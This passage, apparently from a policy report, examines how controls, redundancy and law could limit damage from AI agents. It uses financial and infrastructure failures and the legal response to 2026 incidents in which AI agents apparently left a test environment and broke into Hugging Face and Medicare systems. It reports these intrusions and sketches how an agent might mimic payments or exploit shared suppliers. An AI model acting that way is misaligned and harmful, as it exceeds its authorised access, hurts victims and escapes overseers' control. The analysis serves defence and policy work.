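Knight lost about $10 million a minute and recovered almost nothing. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, because prices in the others had not moved far enough for their trades to be cancelled. If Knight had stopped the program after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at that rate, which it could probably have absorbed.

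Knight had the information to stop much sooner. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated also had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At the day's average pace, the firm's position would have passed $2 million in about a second, and it ended the day at more than 3,000 times that amount. If the loss had stayed proportional to the position, an automatic block at the limit would have cut it to roughly $140,000.

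Knight's staff noticed the problem before they knew how to stop it. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged in heavy trading. Technicians then tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too. The time needed to stop a system includes the time people spend working out what to switch off, and a wrong guess can increase the rate of harm in the meantime. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

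Worryingly, the law already required the control that Knight lacked. Since 2011, SEC rules had obliged brokers to have controls that block orders that would take them past a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's systems and decided that they met the rule, and the chief executive had signed a certificate believing that they did. In its review, the department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders failed.

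The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million over the trading error.

### Design and luck in the Bangladesh Bank theft

Unlike Knight's program, the thieves who attacked Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 were trying to evade detection, and they had prepared for weeks. They stole an employee's login for SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, as the weekend began in Dhaka, they ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account.

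Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the New York Fed rejected the first 35 orders because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again, and five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically. Most of the new orders were for individuals, which was very unusual for Bangladesh Bank. Over the previous eight months it had averaged fewer than two payments per working day and had not paid any individual. Credit card companies could already spot odd patterns in real time, but the New York Fed usually reviewed payments the next day.

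The other 30 orders, worth $850 million, never went through, and luck played a large part. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called the outcome a "total fluke". The address of the Philippine bank due to receive much of the money contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. The match prompted closer scrutiny.

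That judgement is slightly too harsh. Fed staff had queried 12 of the orders by the end of Thursday, partly because the recipients were individuals. By Das and Spicer's account, the name Jupiter raised the alarm only during the full review on Friday. The sanctions check that gave staff a reason to hold payments was also deliberate, but it was designed to find sanctioned companies, not theft. It was unreliable even at that, because four of the five orders that the Fed paid also contained the word Jupiter. These controls gave the Fed a chance to catch the theft, but it might well have missed it without the coincidence of the name.

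Bangladesh Bank got back $20 million of the $101 million because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in the name of a Sri Lankan charity. Fortune (2016) credits Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, with querying the name, while Financial Advisor credits the Sri Lankan bank that received the payment. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared.

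A capable AI agent would be unlikely to misspell "foundation" or get the format wrong. It could also study a customer's past payments and imitate them, so defenders would probably have less of the luck they had in 2016. Real-time fraud scoring would be harder to beat, because 35 large orders in four hours look strange however well written they are. To avoid that check, the agent would have to spread the payments over weeks or months, which would give accountants time to notice the first ones.

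The attempt to recall the $81 million was a series of missed connections:

- The Fed's first query reached Dhaka at nearly 4 a.m. on a weekend, and the thieves had disabled the printer that would have produced it. Staff thought the printer had simply broken.
- Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft around midday on Saturday and emailed the Fed at an address that staff checked only on weekdays. It also tried phone and fax numbers that were for weekdays only.
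- The Fed told Bangladesh Bank on Monday evening, New York time, that it had warned the other banks involved. By then four days had passed.
- The Philippine bank went ahead with the transfers on Tuesday despite requests from Dhaka to stop payment, according to a report on the official investigation in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Somebody had opened the four receiving accounts months earlier with deposits of $500, and the branch manager said she had released the money "out of fear".

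The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for the central banks and other institutions whose accounts it holds. For a time, before making any payment, it also had to phone one of a few named officials in Dhaka whose voices it had on file. Within months, according to another Fortune article (2016), the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers. Companies that use AI agents to save time will feel the same pressure to remove checks that cause delays.

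### Thefts with no recall

The recall failed in 2016, but it was at least possible to ask a bank to return the money. Many cryptocurrency transfers go through no bank and are final as soon as the network confirms them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and US authorities blamed North Korea.

Bybit required several people to approve a transfer. The security company Hacken explains that attackers altered the web page the approvers used to review transactions, so the approvers accepted a transfer whose underlying instruction gave the thieves control. This was a common-cause failure, and another approver using the same altered page would have added little protection. A company could create the same weakness by letting an agent both prepare a payment and write the summary that its human approvers read.

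Anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency on its public ledger, but investigators can usually freeze it only when it reaches a business willing to cooperate. Researchers identified the first addresses linked to the Bybit theft within 18 minutes. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the thieves made thousands of transfers, apparently to overwhelm the people tracing them. One exchange froze about $150,000, but about $200 million passed through an exchange that did not check its customers' identities. Bybit (2026) reported in August that it had recovered $48.4 million and that other firms had frozen about $30.5 million more. Together, these amounts were about 5% of the stolen money, a year and a half after the theft.

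Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, did better after an even bigger theft on 29 October 2026, when about $6.36 billion left its wallets in some 20 minutes. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 37 minutes after the main sweep of the wallets, Tether froze $971 million of the digital dollars it issues, and three minutes later its competitor Circle froze another $823 million. Companies that issue such tokens can block any wallet that holds them. Nobody can block bitcoin or ether this way, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in those. By the next day, Binance said that just under half of the stolen assets had been frozen, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026).

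The type of asset and the thieves' speed both mattered a great deal. A forty-minute response was excellent by the standards of 2016, but it took twice as long as the theft. Thieves who had exchanged the digital dollars for ether in that time would have kept more, and software can make such exchanges very quickly.

Governments intercept little laundered money of any kind. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds. Both figures are old and depend on rough guesses about the total amount of criminal money. They also leave out crimes that never happen because the money would be too hard to spend. Victims who report a theft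 within minutes have a much better chance of recovering their money than these averages suggest. After a few days, though, it is reasonable to expect almost none of it to be recovered.

### Rules for agents that pay and trade

Payment companies began adapting their controls to AI agents in 2025. Mastercard's scheme requires agents to be registered and verified, and gives them substitute card numbers that the customer can restrict. Visa introduced a way for agents to sign their requests cryptographically, so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown bots. Google proposed a payment standard in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy.

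These measures deal mainly with impostors and with disputes over who authorised a purchase. A rogue agent that already has valid credentials would pass the identity check, so protection would depend mostly on the customer's restrictions. A $200 limit on groceries would cap the damage at $200 whatever the agent did. But the new limits may not apply if the agent can use a browser in which its owner has saved an ordinary card.

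The rule that Knight broke already covers a broker's automated orders, whether they come from an old program or a new AI agent. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring how financial firms use AI. It identified gaps in the authorities' data and raised concern about firms' dependence on a few suppliers. If regulators don't know where agents are trading, they will find it hard to check whether the agents' limits are connected.

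Some misuse of money wouldn't break any limit. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Schneier (2021) uses "hack" to mean a clever exploit that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. His examples include tax schemes that combine the laws of several countries, and he cites estimates that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. He expects AI systems to find such loopholes far faster and on a far larger scale than people do. Fraud controls look for unauthorised or abnormal transactions, so they offer little protection against a lawful transaction that the account owner has approved. Legislators can close a loophole, but Schneier notes that this may take years, whereas many software flaws can be fixed in days or weeks.

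### Whose losses have a limit

An agent that can only make payments can lose no more than the account holds plus whatever the bank will lend, so the owner can limit the loss in advance by keeping little money in the account. An agent that trades can lose more than its owner gave it, because it can build up positions much larger than the cash behind them. A trading firm relies on pre-trade limits to cap such losses, and if those limits are missing or disconnected, one program can ruin the firm in a morning.

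The financial system has survived losses like these fairly easily. The $951 million that the thieves tried to take from Bangladesh Bank was about 0.1% of the roughly $800 billion that the New York Fed handled in a day. Some of Knight's money went to other traders, who got better prices, so society as a whole lost much less than Knight did. A thief, however, can use stolen money to do further harm.

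Customers may also avoid losses if the firm is rich enough. Bybit says that it restored its reserves within 72 hours with help from partners and that no client lost money. Binance's co-chief executive said that it had replaced 95% of the stolen assets by early November (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says it's in 'very strong' health after record $6.3B hack*). Both companies used their own wealth and borrowing to protect customers, while most of the stolen money remained unrecovered. A smaller exchange with the same security hole might have had to pass the loss on to its customers.

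This record comes from firms that got into trouble one at a time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and all sell together under stress, making a shock worse. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A trading halt would still give people time to think in either case. But the 2010 pause worked because buyers came back when it ended, and a halt would help much less if most firms still wanted to sell.

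## Do backup systems keep one attack from spreading?

Financial firms have mostly got into trouble one at a time, which left healthy banks and investors to absorb the losses. Engineers try to achieve the same thing through redundancy, giving a system more capacity than it needs so that the parts that survive a failure can carry the extra load. Separated networks keep an intruder who has entered a firm's email from reaching its machinery. Offline backups let the owner rebuild lost systems, and manual operation lets staff carry on without computers.

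Electricity grids have a formal version of this, called the N-1 criterion. The EU's grid rules, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), require whatever keeps running after a fault to cope without breaching safety limits. Operators simulate a list of possible faults, such as the loss of one line or one power station, and prepare a response to any that would breach those limits. The regulation has a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for simultaneous faults with a common cause.

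Redundancy works best when parts fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If each of two servers is down one day in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both will be down about one day in 10,000. If one bad update can crash both, the second server adds little protection against that failure. Accidents sometimes hit a shared weakness by chance, but an attacker can look for one, and so could an AI agent.

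### Manual switching in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account based largely on interviews with the companies' staff, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled substation equipment, apparently to slow repairs.

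The power was back within three to six hours. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. This worked even though the control software was still infected. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which SANS wrote with E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers. Two months later, though, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

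This is good evidence that a backup can limit a deliberate attack. The attackers may have had access for six months or more, and they disrupted three companies at once. They would probably have compromised a second copy of the control software too, but manual switching shared none of the software's weaknesses.

SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation than the Ukrainian companies might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. SANS and E-ISAC thought that automation had also made the Ukrainian companies attractive targets, because it allowed remote control of many substations. They saw nothing in the attack that was specific to Ukraine. A utility that cuts its field crews to save money may not find out how much it has weakened its ability to restore power by hand until it needs to do so.

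### NotPetya and the copy in Ghana

The shipping company Maersk had plenty of backups in June 2017, but the most important ones were all connected to each other. The attack that reached them, NotPetya, began as a Russian military operation against Ukraine. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) traces it to a small family firm in Kyiv that made an accounting program nearly every business in Ukraine used. The attackers took over the firm's update servers and used them to release a program that spread by itself and made computers unusable.

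NotPetya brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Within hours it had also reached hospitals in Pennsylvania, a chocolate factory in Tasmania and Russia's own state oil company, so the attackers don't seem to have controlled where it spread. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

NotPetya got into Maersk's network through the accounting program, which the company had installed on a single computer in its Ukrainian business. Staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network. By then the attack had crippled 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals.

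Technicians found recent backups of almost all of Maersk's individual servers, but no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018) recounts that Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace the rest. This would have protected Maersk well against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped every controller that was connected. The only one left intact was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

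The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to England, and none of its staff had a British visa. According to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

Accounts of how quickly Maersk recovered differ, partly because they measure different things. The chief executive said that affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days and that business was normal after two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). The article also reports that the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Maersk's chairman, technicians reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days while staff handled 80% of the usual work by hand. Deloitte, which helped with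 the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks.

Maersk put its loss at $200 million to $300 million, at most about 3% of one quarter's revenue. Its ships kept sailing, and it reported no lost data. Even this attack left world trade running, which is a fair point in favour of optimism. But Maersk's recovery would have been much harder without the power cut in Ghana, a piece of luck that companies shouldn't count on.

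### A faulty update from a security company

A shared weakness can do similar damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US company whose software watches computers for intruders, sent customers a faulty routine update. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to the kinds of organisation that buy such protection, including airlines, hospitals and banks.

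Stopping the faulty update did not repair the machines, because a computer that can't start can't download a correction. Technicians had to fix many of them one by one. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its own loss at $500 million.

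A spare Windows server was no help if it had received the same update, but Apple and Linux computers kept working. The failure began in the security software itself, which is evidence against counting such software as an independent barrier. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a bad one should show up in a small group before it reaches everyone. That works well for mistakes that cause an immediate crash, but less well for deliberate tampering that the first group doesn't notice.

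### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The argument for containment assumes that a national blackout would require many separately run networks to fail. On 28 April 2025, problems that began in Spain brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the official inquiry's findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The inquiry found no single root cause and did not list a cyberattack among the contributing factors.

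The main problem was high voltage. Power stations can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects the station to save it from damage. The station then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more stations disconnect.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how fast this happened. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost 928 megawatts across several regions. Including smaller losses in the preceding minute, the grid had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts. That was about a tenth of Spain's demand, yet Spain and Portugal then lost all of their supply, as Digital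 Substation notes.

Spain had spare equipment for lowering the voltage. At 12:32 its operators had connected about 58% of the capacity of their shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to connect the rest manually. Manual switching had restored Ukraine's power over several hours, but it was too slow for an emergency that developed in seconds.

Both countries' automatic emergency systems activated fast enough and as designed, but they cut off some customers to balance a shortage of generation, which could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Extra generators were also less independent than they seemed, because the same voltage rise reached many of them and some had protective settings that disconnected them too early. The inquiry's simulations suggest that larger reserves of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

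Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, puts much of the blame for the 2025 blackout on power stations. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it describes a series of events that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and accuses some generators of disconnecting wrongly or failing to control voltage as the rules required. The operator has an interest in blaming the generators. The official inquiry also found faults with them, but identified the operator's manual switching and Spain's unusually high voltage limit as contributing factors, and did not assign liability.

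The blackout did stop near the French border. Automatic equipment disconnected Spain from the rest of the European grid, which kept the failure from spreading, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. In France, only a small area in the south lost power, and only briefly. Operators then used the connection to France to restore electricity to the first Spanish substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Several regions failed to restart on their own, so operators had to restore their power from neighbouring areas.

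Spain's economy minister made a preliminary estimate that the blackout cost at most €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The country's main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of Spain's annual output (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even the higher figure is modest for a nationwide blackout, but Spain was able to meet almost all electricity demand again by the next morning. A blackout lasting weeks could cost much more per day as emergency fuel, medicine and food ran out.

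| Failure | Time to recover | What the recovery relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | 3 to 6 hours for customers, months for the companies | Field staff who could work the breakers by hand |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 2 weeks for business, 5 weeks for all its technology | One disconnected server, and staff working manually |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About a week for most machines | Technicians repairing computers individually |
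| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal | Power from neighbouring countries, and stations able to restart alone |

All these recoveries depended on people or equipment that the original failure had not disabled. A wider failure would leave fewer people and less equipment available. For instance, Maersk could bring in more than 130 people from Deloitte, but those people could not have rebuilt every large company in the world at once.

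### Networks that depend on each other

The blackout also disrupted the communications needed to restore power, since telephone networks need electricity. Grid operators kept their own voice systems, but those of many power stations and local distribution companies failed, which slowed the restoration. Across the two countries, telecommunications traffic fell by 83% and payment systems stopped, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*.

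*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) showed mathematically that two networks that rely on each other can collapse abruptly where a single network would shrink gradually. The paper was motivated by Italy's 2003 blackout, in which the loss of power stations disabled parts of the communications network that controlled other power stations.

In their model, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. Random damage to the first network disables the lost nodes' partners in the second, which breaks up the second network. Nodes cut off from its largest cluster then fail too, disabling their partners in the first network, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

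For networks with links placed at random, let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *S* the share still working at the end. The results are:

- single network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))
- two dependent networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square appears because a node now has to belong to the main cluster in both networks. With four links per node, a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly as the initial damage grows, and reaches zero at 75% damage. The dependent networks collapse when the initial damage reaches about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% to practically zero. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

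If real infrastructure behaves this way, a record of modest failures is little reassurance. A system could survive 38% damage and fail completely at 40%, and people who studied the earlier failure might not predict the threshold.

However, the model is heavily simplified. It treats electricity as a matter of whether nodes are connected and ignores how current and voltage behave. It also assumes that every node depends completely on one partner, that initial damage is random, and that nobody repairs anything during the cascade. In practice, dependence is not always complete. For example, a telephone mast with a battery can keep working for a while without the grid.

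Later researchers found that such details can change the result. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin (2010) showed that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner. Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and E. A. Leicht (2012) modelled networks that can pass excess load to each other, and found that adding some connections reduces large cascades but adding too many makes them worse. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) used a more realistic model of a power grid and found that linking the grid to a communications network could reduce the risk of cascades, because better control outweighed the added dependence.

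Amir Bashan and colleagues (2013), however, found that in networks laid out in space, even a small share of dependent nodes could make the collapse abrupt. These models can't show how close a particular country is to a threshold, but they support reducing dependence where it matters most. The inquiry into the Iberian blackout, for example, recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks.

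### What an agent could reach through one supplier

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each reached thousands of organisations through a single supplier. An agent that gained control of a cloud provider, a software updater or a package library, where programmers get ready-made code, might also affect far more systems than it could break into individually. How far it could spread would depend heavily on which of these it entered and what access it had.

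Cloud computing is highly concentrated. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received roughly 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses disrupted services in its northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. Banks, messaging apps and government websites in other countries had trouble because they relied, directly or indirectly, on that one region.

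Spreading machines across many locations doesn't help much if they are all controlled from the same place. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, has data centres in hundreds of cities. On 18 November 2025 it sent a faulty file to all of them, and sites including X and ChatGPT became unavailable to many people. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. The shared failure also made the diagnosis harder, and its engineers at first suspected an attack.

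These outages came from the providers' own systems, and an ordinary customer's agent would not start with access to them. Cloud companies separate their customers from one another, so control of one account should expose only what that customer rents or can reach. The limited evidence from 2026 is encouraging, since the agents that misused a customer's application on Modal did not breach Modal's own platform. The separation would protect much less if the provider had put the agent in charge of running the platform.

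Package libraries are more open by design, because many thousands of people publish code there. In September 2025, attackers altered packages on npm, the main library for the JavaScript programming language. Those packages normally had more than two billion downloads a week in total. Other people noticed quickly, the harmful versions were gone within hours, and researchers who traced the attackers' accounts found only trivial sums. Later that month, a self-spreading program compromised more than 500 npm packages, by CISA's count. The first attack shows how well a watchful community can respond, but unlike NotPetya, neither attack was designed to destroy the computers it reached.

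The agents in the 2026 incidents came close to this kind of access when they planted doctored software on OpenAI's internal server and drafted a change to Hugging Face's private code. In both cases, they got past some of the barriers that protect a supplier's customers. But neither case shows that an agent could have spread harm to millions of customers, who would still have had to download and run the altered code.

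Moving to a large cloud supplier such as Amazon may well reduce the number of successful attacks, because the supplier can afford better security than most of its customers. But a failure there affects many customers at once, which makes the worst case larger even if typical damage falls. Keeping a second supplier helps only if it doesn't rely on the same underlying software or services, and many customers would struggle to find out. Regulators would also need to watch smaller companies, since NotPetya started at a family firm that few people outside Ukraine had heard of.

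## Can the law restrain an agent it cannot punish?

A fine or a prison sentence works only on someone who wants to avoid it, whereas a payment limit stops an agent whether or not it cares about money. Today's AI agents also own nothing and are not legal persons. The law therefore has to act on the agent's developer, the user who gave it a task, and the host (the company whose computers it runs on).

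The law can deter people from letting a harmful agent loose, authorise somebody to stop it, force those who know about an incident to disclose it, and make someone pay for the damage. The agent's indifference to punishment matters most for deterrence. A judge can still order a hosting provider to switch off the server an agent runs on, even if the threat of punishment has no effect on the agent.

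### Deterring the people around the agent

The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), start from Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. A robot is a more extreme case, because it gives a penalty no weight unless its designers make it do so. The law therefore has to deter the designers instead.

How much the threat of liability worries developers depends on how likely they are to have to pay. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, but victims trace the agent and win in court only one time in five. A developer that cares only about money would expect to pay $2 million, so it would spend too little on prevention. Courts would have to award $50 million in each successful case to raise the expected payment to $10 million.

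Tracing an agent can be hard. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the law professor Gillian Hadfield warned that a business must register a name and an address where people can sue it, but an agent can start trading with neither. She proposed that agents register too, each with a person or company answerable for it. Registration would help with agents that make purchases and sign contracts, but an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to identify itself. Some victims don't know they have been attacked. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a briefing from the US law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic said two of the three organisations its agents compromised had not noticed.

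Penalties may also be too small. California's main law on advanced AI caps a developer's penalty at $1 million per violation. To a company worth a trillion dollars, that is like ten cents to somebody with $100,000. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to face criminal liability because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

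The threat of prosecution seems to get lawyers' attention. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to test an agent with reduced safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on. Having to sign such a record might make a manager more cautious, or it might only produce a file that helps in court. Knight Capital's chief executive did sign a certificate for trading controls that didn't work.

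### Who is liable when nobody intended the act

A court can't try an AI agent, so a victim or prosecutor has to find a person or company to hold responsible. This is easiest when a user told the agent to do something illegal. A business can also be liable when its agent simply makes a mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Hosting companies are harder to hold liable, since they usually have no general duty to inspect what their customers run.

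If nobody gave an illegal instruction, a criminal case raises the question of intent. The leading American precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet in November 1988 to show how weak its security was. He meant the program to spread quietly. It was supposed to check each computer for an existing copy and leave if it found one. But an administrator could have kept the program out by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check the same computer. Copies piled up and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

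Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the appeal court held that the government didn't have to prove that he had. The word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to accessing the computers without authorisation, which Morris had intended to do. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Congress has since rewritten the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the main damage offences that begin with a break-in still require intentional access. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause covering anyone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could count as reckless, and cite *Morris* in support.

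The precedent offers a prosecutor only limited help. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the consequences, whereas OpenAI says it wanted its agents to stay inside a test. Showing that OpenAI was reckless about damage would not prove that it intended to gain access, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. *Morris* would apply much more clearly to a user who sent an agent to break into one company and then found that it had broken into fifty.

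Australian and UK law have similar problems. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent can't legally have intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of whoever deployed it. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 where somebody releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

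Civil claims are easier because a victim can often win by proving carelessness. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss the law compensates. The developer can contest each point. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the kind an agent is most likely to cause. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software.

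Hadfield predicted in 2024 that courts would struggle to hold people responsible for agents' strangest behaviour, because the law rarely imposes liability for what people could not have foreseen. But after the summer of 2026, a developer can hardly say that it never imagined an agent leaving its test environment. OpenAI had seen its own agents do so weeks before they reached Hugging Face. A California law, AB 316, also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether they caused it.

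### What authorities did about OpenAI

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after somebody notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had broken consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

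The first lawsuit came from a non-profit, not from the government or the victim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, but is not seeking damages. To establish its right to sue, it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The case could test AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted alone. But California's anti-hacking law mostly covers people who act "knowingly", and removing that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

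An Australian taskforce was to examine whether OpenAI had committed an offence, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that by November the *Guardian* was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties. Reporters asked Prime Minister Albanese whether that was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

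The Australian government instead accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and promised a regulator able to impose "significant penalties". One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The new offence would avoid the problem Hattie described, because prosecutors could focus on the missing precautions and would not need to prove that anybody meant the agent to break in. Courts would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable for a technology that its developers can't fully predict.

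### Duties to report an incident

Disclosure can shorten the time to stop an agent, and it lets other organisations fix the vulnerability the agent used. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, before telling the victim. Older breach-notification laws helped little here because they mostly put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, and that organisation had not noticed the breach. Newer laws put it on AI developers.

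| Law | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No, and its thresholds resemble California's |
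| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Main high-risk rules postponed, mostly to December 2027 | No |
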